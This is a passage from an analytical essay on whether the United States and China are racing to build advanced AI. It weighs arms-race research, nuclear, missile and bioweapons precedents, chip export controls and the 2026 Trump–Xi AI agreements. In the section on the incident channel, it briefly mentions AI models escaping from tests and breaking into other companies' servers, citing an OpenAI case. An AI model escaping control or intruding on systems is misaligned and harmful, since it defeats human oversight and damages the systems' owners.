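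The most relevant finding for the United States and China comes from *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002), which covers disputes between states of all sizes. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war between two major states and between two minor ones, but not between a major state and a minor one. Among major states, this pattern disappeared after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are one plausible explanation, but wars between major powers are so rare that their absence proves little. Two nuclear powers with a 1% risk of war each year would still have a 45% chance of avoiding war for 80 years.

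More recent data also give little sign that military spending provokes wars. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found no short-run effect on conflict. Ten years after a 12% rise in a country's military spending, conflict was about 2% less likely, a fall of roughly half a percentage point given that the countries were in conflict 26% of the time. Most of those conflicts were civil wars, though, and a government that arms against rebels isn't in a race with another state. For pairs of countries, an 11% rise in joint spending was followed ten years later by a 5.3% fall in the probability of conflict, but only if the count included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies. Joint spending can also rise when only one of the two is arming.

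### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

After Sample's first article, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. It is direct if arming itself frightens a rival into attacking, and indirect if arming strengthens hardliners who then handle the next dispute badly. It is spurious if states arm and fight for the same underlying reason. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* argues that the link is spurious because political conflicts both drive arms races and cause wars.

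A spurious link could easily produce the figures that researchers have found. Imagine 1,000 disputes, 200 of them between bitter enemies. Bitter enemies go to war in 30% of their disputes and other states in 5%, and arming makes no difference to either. But bitter enemies arm against each other before 60% of their disputes, and other states before only 10%:

- **After an arms race** there are 120 disputes between bitter enemies and 80 between others. They lead to 36 + 4 = 40 wars, a rate of 20%.
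- **Without an arms race** there are 80 disputes between bitter enemies and 720 between others. They lead to 24 + 36 = 60 wars, a rate of 7.5%.

Arms races that caused nothing can produce almost exactly the pattern in the real data. States also arm because they expect a war, which would produce the same correlation with the cause running the other way. Gibler and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing rivals with other rivals and by modelling disputes and wars separately, but the most hostile rivals are still the most likely to arm. Specialists still disagree about whether arms races cause war or are a symptom of rivalry.

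If arms races and wars are linked only because disputes cause both, slowing an AI race would do little to prevent a war over Taiwan, because the dispute over the island would remain. If arms races themselves make war more likely, slowing down could help even if the dispute remained. The statistics also fit AI poorly because they measure military budgets and troop numbers, and a technology company could double its spending on data centres without changing either. The studies look only at disputes and war, so they have no bearing on loss of control over AI.

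### The atomic bomb

In 1939, physicists urged the American government to work on an atomic bomb. They had good reason to fear a German one, because chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom months earlier. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a case study written partly for people developing AI, notes that scientists in many countries knew in advance how much the technology might matter. A race needs people to believe that a technology might matter this much, and in this case they were right.

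The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942 in the mistaken belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb. The German authorities decided against a full-scale attempt that same year. Late in 1944, Allied investigators captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around then because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

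The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but it continued after that fear had ended. By then the government had spent close to two billion dollars, it was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Critics of an AI race can fairly conclude that a crash programme may outlive its justification, so proof that China was not racing might come too late to stop an American programme. But the war gave the United States a reason to finish the bomb that a peacetime AI programme would not have.

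The Manhattan Project also had to consider whether its bomb might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion heated the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, a remark quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In the precipice model, Compton's enmity was below 1, because he thought a Nazi victory would be less bad than a disaster that killed everyone.

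The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They were confident before the first test that it would, and a 1946 report explained why. At the highest temperatures the report considered, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But the bombs of the time could not heat nearly enough air to reach those temperatures, and a further kind of energy loss widened the margin.

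This case counts against the simplest version of the safety-speed trade-off. Scientists who believed they were racing Hitler still checked whether their work could cause a catastrophe, and at least one of their leaders said he would rather lose than cause it. But a few physicists could do the check with existing theory while everyone else carried on, so the project never had to choose between a long delay and a serious risk. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Many AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times higher than Compton's limit, and AI development has continued.

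The argument about the atmosphere held up, but 12 years later, in 1954, American scientists of similar ability made a serious mistake about a related question. They tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

### The missile gap

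In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. A month later a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which called for a large increase in missile spending. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a promise to close the "missile gap".

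The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961 analysts with new satellite photographs cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers, and the true number was about four. Earlier analysts had little evidence except what Soviet industry could produce, and they assumed it would produce that much. But Soviet leaders had decided not to build their clumsy first-generation missile in large numbers. Anyone who infers China's AI plans from its supply of chips and engineers risks the same mistake. A chip count is useful for estimating what a country could do, but its government may plan to use the chips differently.

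Eisenhower had doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. U-2 photographs showed no sign of a large deployment, but they covered only part of the country, and he didn't want to reveal the secret flights by publishing them. A government can therefore face public pressure to race even when its own intelligence is reassuring. The same could happen with AI if the best evidence about Chinese projects came from spies.

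Correcting the US overestimate of Soviet long-range missiles didn't end the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of long-range missiles. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles until it had more than the United States, around 1970.

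The historian Niall Ferguson considers this period the right one to compare with the present. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) argues that AI companies and the two superpowers are in barely controlled races, and calls for a rapid move to a new détente built on AI arms control. However, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. A détente without such a crisis would be better, but the early 1960s aren't a precedent for one.

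### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and possession of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did secret weapons research. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

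In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. The case became much clearer after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Western researchers then visited the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

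For roughly 15 years, a superpower broke a treaty on a huge scale, and even a fatal accident did not expose it. Biological weapons are unusually easy to hide because the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax. Advocates of racing can reasonably cite this case against any AI agreement that relies on trust. The case also gives reason to doubt that an AI accident would warn everyone, since a government that controls the site and the press may be able to pass the accident off as something else.

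It is less clear why the Soviet leaders cheated. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly continuing it. If that belief drove the Soviet programme, the two countries were in a trust dilemma, and inspections of American laboratories might have helped. If Soviet leaders wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, it was a prisoner's dilemma, and only the prospect of being caught could have restrained them. Alibek's account supports the trust dilemma, but officials may have told their scientists about an American programme only to motivate them.

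The United States lost little by complying with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and American officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use. A state can tolerate a lot of cheating if the forbidden weapon wouldn't decide a war. If superintelligence did give a decisive advantage, a single undetected violation could be enough to defeat the states that complied, and relying on a treaty as lax as the 1972 convention would be reckless.

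### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

*Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, an essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the project, concludes from the hydrogen bomb that people will apparently build any weapon they can. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a counterexample, at least for the 30 years it lasted. Both superpowers could build defences against nuclear missiles, and both had started. They agreed to limit themselves to two sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site each.

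The logic was that defences would make the race in missiles worse. A state that feared its missiles would not get through could build more of them, usually for less than the defences cost. A state with a good shield might also be tempted to strike first and rely on the shield to stop the few enemy missiles that survived. One hundred interceptors could stop at most 100 of the thousands of warheads each side was acquiring, so neither could escape retaliation.

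The treaty worked largely because each side could check on the other without entering its territory. A nationwide defence needed enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph. The treaty restricted where these radars could go, and both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The violation was serious, but the satellites detected it long before it could have changed the military balance. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted the violation, and they later dismantled the radar.

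Both sides also gave up fairly little by limiting missile defence, which was expensive and didn't work very well. In 1976 the United States closed the one site it was allowed to keep. It withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when its leaders wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. While the treaty was in force, the race shifted to warheads. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile.

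Broader agreements have been even rarer. According to Coe and Dalton (2023), states have attempted comprehensive limits on arming only twice, first among the major powers between the world wars and then between the superpowers early in the Cold War. Governments that want to restrain AI would probably do better to follow the missile defence treaty by limiting one dangerous activity that outsiders can see. Very large training runs are the obvious candidate, because outsiders could watch data centres much as they watched radars under the treaty. But developers could then shift their effort to something the agreement didn't cover, such as improving algorithms, much as the superpowers shifted to warheads.

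### What carries over to AI

False estimates and programmes that outlive their purpose could occur in a race for almost any technology, and nothing about AI makes them less likely. The record of treaties is harder to apply because the United States and the Soviet Union owned their nuclear weapons and decided how many to build, while private companies build the most capable American AI. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme by announcing it. Missile manufacturers lobbied, but they couldn't deploy a missile that the government hadn't ordered. AI companies have their own reasons to keep developing the technology. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political group backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year and argues that AI rules would let China gain superiority.

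Civilian nuclear power may be a better guide to how private developers behave. Ferguson notes that after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. Each company had learned that a competitor's accident could ruin its own business. This is an encouraging precedent for cooperation among American AI companies, but the utilities already had a federal regulator and were not competing to be the first to invent a more powerful reactor.

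States would also give up far more by limiting AI than by limiting earlier weapons, because AI has civilian uses. Nobody outside the armed forces missed the missile defences that the superpowers gave up, whereas a limit on AI could mean less medical research, lower profits and fewer jobs. Ferguson mentions possible capital spending of up to $9 trillion on AI over five years. The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's money, less than half a percent of that. However, a country could give up only the most dangerous AI systems and keep most of the benefits, which is not possible with a bomb.

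AI would be harder to verify than missile defence but easier than biological weapons. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a radar, but its purpose is as hard to judge from above as a vaccine plant's. AI also progresses much faster. The Krasnoyarsk radar was under construction for years, so the Americans had time to argue about it for six years. If a few months' lead in AI mattered as much as some people fear, the race would be over before a dispute that long was settled.

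Rendall and colleagues regard defeat and war as familiar dangers of arms races, and loss of control as a new one. Earlier races offer partial precedents for harm to the developer. Physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and anthrax from a Soviet weapons facility killed people in Sverdlovsk. But a missile in its silo posed little danger to its owner, so the superpowers had much more to fear from each other's weapons than from their own. If advanced AI also endangers its developer, each government has a selfish reason for caution that it lacked in the missile race, but only to the extent that it believes in the danger. The physicists of 1942 could check their fear against known nuclear physics, and they largely agreed on the answer. AI researchers have no comparable theory, and their estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty.

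## Whether the United States and China are racing

An AI race between states can lead to a war or to an accident caused by haste only if governments believe that being first matters a great deal and act on that belief. American officials have overestimated their rivals before, during the Manhattan Project and over the supposed missile gap, so it is worth checking whether the United States and China are racing now and what each is trying to achieve.

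### What would count as a race

Fast AI progress in both the United States and China isn't enough to show that they are racing, because companies would build AI for profit even if only one country had the technology. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line and a winner with a decisive edge, and AI development may have neither.

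Five signs would make a capability race more likely:

- Both governments want the same thing and think that most of the benefit goes to whoever gets it first.
- Each speeds up in response to the other's moves.
- The state directs the work, instead of leaving the goal and the pace to companies.
- Each hides its progress from the other.
- Each accepts costs and dangers that it would refuse if it had no rival.

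Secrecy and state direction are fairly weak signs that the United States and China are racing. Companies also keep secrets from domestic competitors, and governments direct many projects, such as railways, without racing anyone. Speeding up in response to a rival comes closest to the definition of a capability race, but it is the hardest sign to observe because nobody knows how fast either country would have gone alone.

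### American goals

The White House opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. That declaration does not specify what the country would have to dominate. President Biden's senior officials seem to have had AGI in mind. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, ChatGPT's release made key officials more concerned about AGI. Many people in Washington policy circles came to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. In January 2025 Axios reported that Biden's senior staff had planned every move to keep China from building it first.

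President Trump's advisers are less convinced. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. In October 2025 the magazine Phenomenal World described this as a change in Washington's strategy, from trying to keep important chips away from China to wanting to export a complete American "stack" of chips, data storage and models.

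A contest for customers has no fixed end, so neither government would have to fear an irreversible defeat. If American companies won most of the world's customers in 2027, Chinese companies could win some of them back in 2028. Katzke and Futerman rely on a similar distinction in *The Manhattan Trap*. A government can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and in early 2025 they thought a general lead was what most American politicians wanted.

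Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could refer to either contest. Since September 2026 his administration has called all AI "super intelligence", so an official who talks about winning at super intelligence may mean chatbots.

### Chinese goals

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Its most comprehensive strategy since then, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer describes the initiative's most urgent aims as boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population. The State Council's adoption targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models a year or two behind the best American ones.

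Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he argues that Chinese developers are instead competing to get good results from less computing power, to spread AI through the economy, and to build it into robots and other machines. He attributes this partly to government policy and partly to constraints on Chinese industry.

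Given those constraints, efficiency is weak evidence of what the developers want, because a company short of chips would try to use them efficiently whether it wanted to build AGI or a cheap customer-service bot. The emphasis on adoption is better evidence, because a government that expected AGI to settle the competition within a few years would have little reason to set adoption targets for 2030.

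Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as their American competitors do. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a beginning. He said the eventual aim was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want AGI. Wu was speaking to customers for Alibaba's computing services, so he had a commercial reason to promise a great deal, as an American chief executive would.

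The Chinese government's references to AGI are hard to interpret. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious idea. Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach.

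Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) dispute the view that China has turned away from AGI. They agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but say the state still sponsors AGI research. It backs several approaches, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by interacting with the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI.

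Much of this disagreement is about how to classify the same work. Transformer also reports that prominent Chinese scientists favour embodied AI, but treats this as a sign that they are not following the American path. A programme to put robots in factories could be industrial policy, AGI research or both. Knowing whether the robots' data is used to train general models, and who pays for that training, would help to classify it. On present evidence, some companies in both countries share the goal of superintelligence, while their governments mostly emphasise other goals.

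### The claim that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

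*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage by a writer who compares how people in the United States and China describe AI competition. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the US-China race story don't match how people in China talk about AI. He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but that it is mainly between American companies.

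In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably weren't enough to reach it. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of large spending on anything like a Manhattan Project.

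A second study, which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three co-authors, looks at how the story spread in the United States. They followed it through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and compared what companies said with what they stood to gain. Transformer's article, by one of the co-authors, gives examples:

- In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
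- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the AI war. His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and in support of every policy it proposed.

These examples show that American companies promoted the story and often benefited from it, but the story could still be true. Examples also can't establish that it comes "almost entirely" from one side. To test that claim, researchers would need a representative sample of statements from both countries, classified by people who don't know who made them.

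Public statements are weaker evidence about China than about the United States. American companies lobby in public, while Chinese officials can make plans without explaining them publicly, as Soviet leaders did with biological weapons. The lack of obvious signs of a race in Chinese public debate is therefore some evidence against one, but it can't rule out a secret race.

The evidence is also ageing. Advisers who doubted in 2025 that AGI was close have since seen AI prove famous mathematical conjectures, and some may have changed their minds. Chan's testimony is more recent, but it also predates the autumn of 2026. Ferguson, by contrast, thinks that both the companies and the superpowers are racing, and wrote in June 2026 that only money and physical limits restrain them.

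Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion seems sound if it means that nobody has produced good evidence of a state-led Chinese sprint to superintelligence. But it doesn't show that China is holding back in the sense used in the earlier trust dilemma, where a state that holds back develops AI slowly and with full precautions. Chinese companies are only months behind the leaders and are moving about as fast. An American government could therefore accept Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of China's motives and still worry that a Chinese company would reach AGI first if the United States paused for two years.

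### Who directs the work and who pays

Neither the United States nor China has announced a state programme to build AGI. The nearest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025 and likened to the Manhattan Project. It brings together the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data to help researchers make discoveries with AI, and building AGI is not a stated aim. American companies choose their own goals and raise most of their own money.

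The Chinese government publishes more plans than the US government and has more influence over lenders. But Transformer reports that China has made no concerted move to centralise control of its computing power, which the article describes as necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. China does have a national scheme to link data centres in different regions. This could make it easier to concentrate computing power later, though it also serves ordinary users.

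A few public commitments give a sense of scale:

| Commitment | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, a data-centre plan by OpenAI and its partners (January 2025) | $500 billion over 4 years | $125 billion |
| Bank of China's financing for the AI industry (January 2025) | 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over 5 years | $28 billion |
| Alibaba's cloud and AI investment (February 2025) | 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over 3 years | $18 billion |
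| The Pentagon's request for AI (2024) | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Companies can announce more than they spend, and borrowers must repay bank loans. The American money is overwhelmingly private. The Pentagon's later requests were much larger, but a good part of that money was for drones and other autonomous vehicles. The Bank of China is state-owned, so its promise is a better sign of government support, but it covers the whole industry and not just the most advanced models.

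Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. This exaggerates the difference, because Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba is a fairer comparison, and its planned spending is still only about a seventh of Stargate's yearly figure. But low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition, because a Chinese company that can't buy the best chips has fewer ways to spend $100 billion on AI.

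State direction is therefore a weak sign of a race in the United States. It is a stronger sign in China, but the Chinese government is mainly directing companies to adopt AI and make chips.

### Whether each side responds to the other

If American and Chinese spending both rose by 30% a year for purely domestic reasons, a graph of the two would look just like a race. The timing of particular decisions is better evidence of whether the two countries are responding to each other.

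The United States has fairly clearly been responding to China. China's 2017 plan alarmed people in the American technology industry and armed forces. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited China's progress when it recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

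Some policies that appear to respond to a rival's progress were already planned, and the progress is only cited to justify them. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Sacks then said that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back. But Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to revoke it, before R1 existed.

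China has responded too, mainly to American restrictions. Asia Times (2026) reported in July a consensus among Chinese commentators that further controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Phenomenal World considered Biden's controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which Washington takes harsher measures to slow Chinese AI and China, under pressure, looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

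China's effort to make its own chips is a response to American export controls, but that doesn't quite make it a capability race. A country that loses access to foreign chips has good reason to make its own, even if it has never thought about AGI. Europeans likewise looked for other suppliers when Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, and they weren't racing Russia. The evidence for a race would be stronger if Beijing had sped up work on the most advanced models because it feared that an American company was about to build AGI, but there is little sign of that so far.

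Whether the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence matters less for the risk of war. If each American restriction makes China more hostile, and each Chinese countermeasure convinces the United States that it needs another restriction, the two governments could end up in a crisis even if neither has tried to build superintelligence.

### Secrecy

Rendall and colleagues observe that secrecy and technology controls are weaker for AI development than they were for nuclear weapons. Chinese companies are in some ways more open than American ones. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of powerful models, so anyone can download them, including American competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, but they would do that to protect their business even without a foreign rival.

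Publishing models openly suits a country that is behind, because it attracts users and outside developers, and the leader learns relatively little from models weaker than its own. A Chinese company that took the lead might stop publishing, so the current policy of openness is weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than it seems.

China also shows signs of growing caution. In 2025 Reuters reported that China had, for security reasons, told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad.

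The proposal has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. A government trying to hide its progress would be unlikely to leave these gaps. But officials would have a list and a licensing system ready if they later wanted to keep more technology at home, so the final version will be worth comparing with the draft.

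### Costs and dangers each side accepts

Chip sales are a good test of how urgently a government treats the competition, because a government in a close race shouldn't sell its rival the means to win. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a stronger incentive to build its own. That argument makes much more sense in a long contest for customers than in a race where a few months could decide who rules the world. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as though it were racing.

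Policy moved the other way on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing chips. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and only with a licence, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He also played down earlier differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the restrictions. American chip policy seems to be a compromise between officials who want to sell to China and those who want to slow it down.

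Chinese companies have been surprisingly reluctant to buy H200s. Bessent said they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. An invented example shows how this reluctance could affect a race. Suppose Chinese chipmakers can supply 1 unit of computing power this year and imports could add another unit every year. If companies buy the imports, domestic output grows by 20% a year, because local chipmakers have fewer customers. If they buy only Chinese chips, it grows by 60% a year. Refusing the imports then leaves China with less new computing power in the first two years but more from the third.

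| Year | New supply with imports | New supply from Chinese chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 6.6 |

A country that refuses imports gets half as much computing power in the first year, and doesn't get more than it would have with imports until the third. Even after four years, its accumulated total would be slightly lower (9.3 units against 9.4). A government that expected someone to build AGI within two years would buy every chip it could get, while one planning for the 2030s might well refuse.

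The shortage of orders therefore suggests that Beijing isn't sprinting, but it could also have other causes. Chinese officials have worried publicly that Nvidia's chips might contain back doors, and buyers might expect Washington to cut off supplies again. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips abroad, so at least some of them want more computing power than they can get at home.

It is harder to judge how willing each country is to accept danger. American politicians often use China as an argument against regulation, but many would oppose regulation anyway. The Chinese government has not obviously given up precautions for speed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point to a 2024 party resolution that proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and to the opening in February 2025 of a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. These steps show that officials are interested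 in safety, but not that they would delay an important model. It would be clearer evidence if Chinese regulators had held back a leading company's best model because it might escape control, but no such case is public.

### What the two presidents agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start official talks, the first on AI between the two countries under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports. Xi then visited Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the results that the White House published late on 25 September:

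- Both sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI.
- A US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue would discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November.
- The two governments would set up a communication channel for SI incidents, which some people have compared to the Cold War hotline.

The White House did not define an incident or say what each side would have to tell the other. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it isn't clear whether Washington would have to report it, or how soon. It also isn't clear whether Washington would have to report a break-in at an American company. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a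 nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of certain missile tests. An AI agreement could similarly list the events that require a call.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but they didn't define it.

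Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might apply only to something like an invasion. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer examines the evidence or merely presses a button. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

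The Chinese government's account of the meeting contains much less about AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's opinion, not as something the two sides agreed. It doesn't mention military decisions, guardrails or the incident channel. It still uses the term "artificial intelligence". Governments often publish different accounts of the same meeting, so the omissions don't mean that Bessent was wrong. But Beijing could more easily disown a promise that appears only in American statements.

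On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi gives up little by calling for coordination, since a country that is behind has more to gain from rules that would slow the leader. His support would be better evidence of restraint if he had accepted a limit on Chinese companies.

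Talks are poor evidence that two countries aren't racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military decisions, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls also remained unresolved after Shenzhen.

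Even a vaguely defined channel could prevent a war if it let one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. It would not slow development, because neither president has agreed to limit training, share test results or admit inspectors. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could start by publishing a joint definition of an incident.

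## Other explanations of arms races, and what each predicts

How worrying an AI race is depends on why the competitors are racing. If the United States is speeding up because it fears China, a Chinese pause might let it slow down. A pause would change much less if American companies are chasing customers. Political scientists have several explanations of why states compete in arms, and these predict different responses when one side slows down or pulls further ahead.

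Many researchers doubt that "arms race" is the right name for competition in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon, though they agree that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre points out that military spending on AI is growing far more slowly than spending does in a real arms race, and he sees the competition as closer to an ordinary security dilemma. These objections matter less for theories that explain races by fear, profit or misjudgement, because those theories can apply to data centres as well as missiles.

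### Richardson's equations

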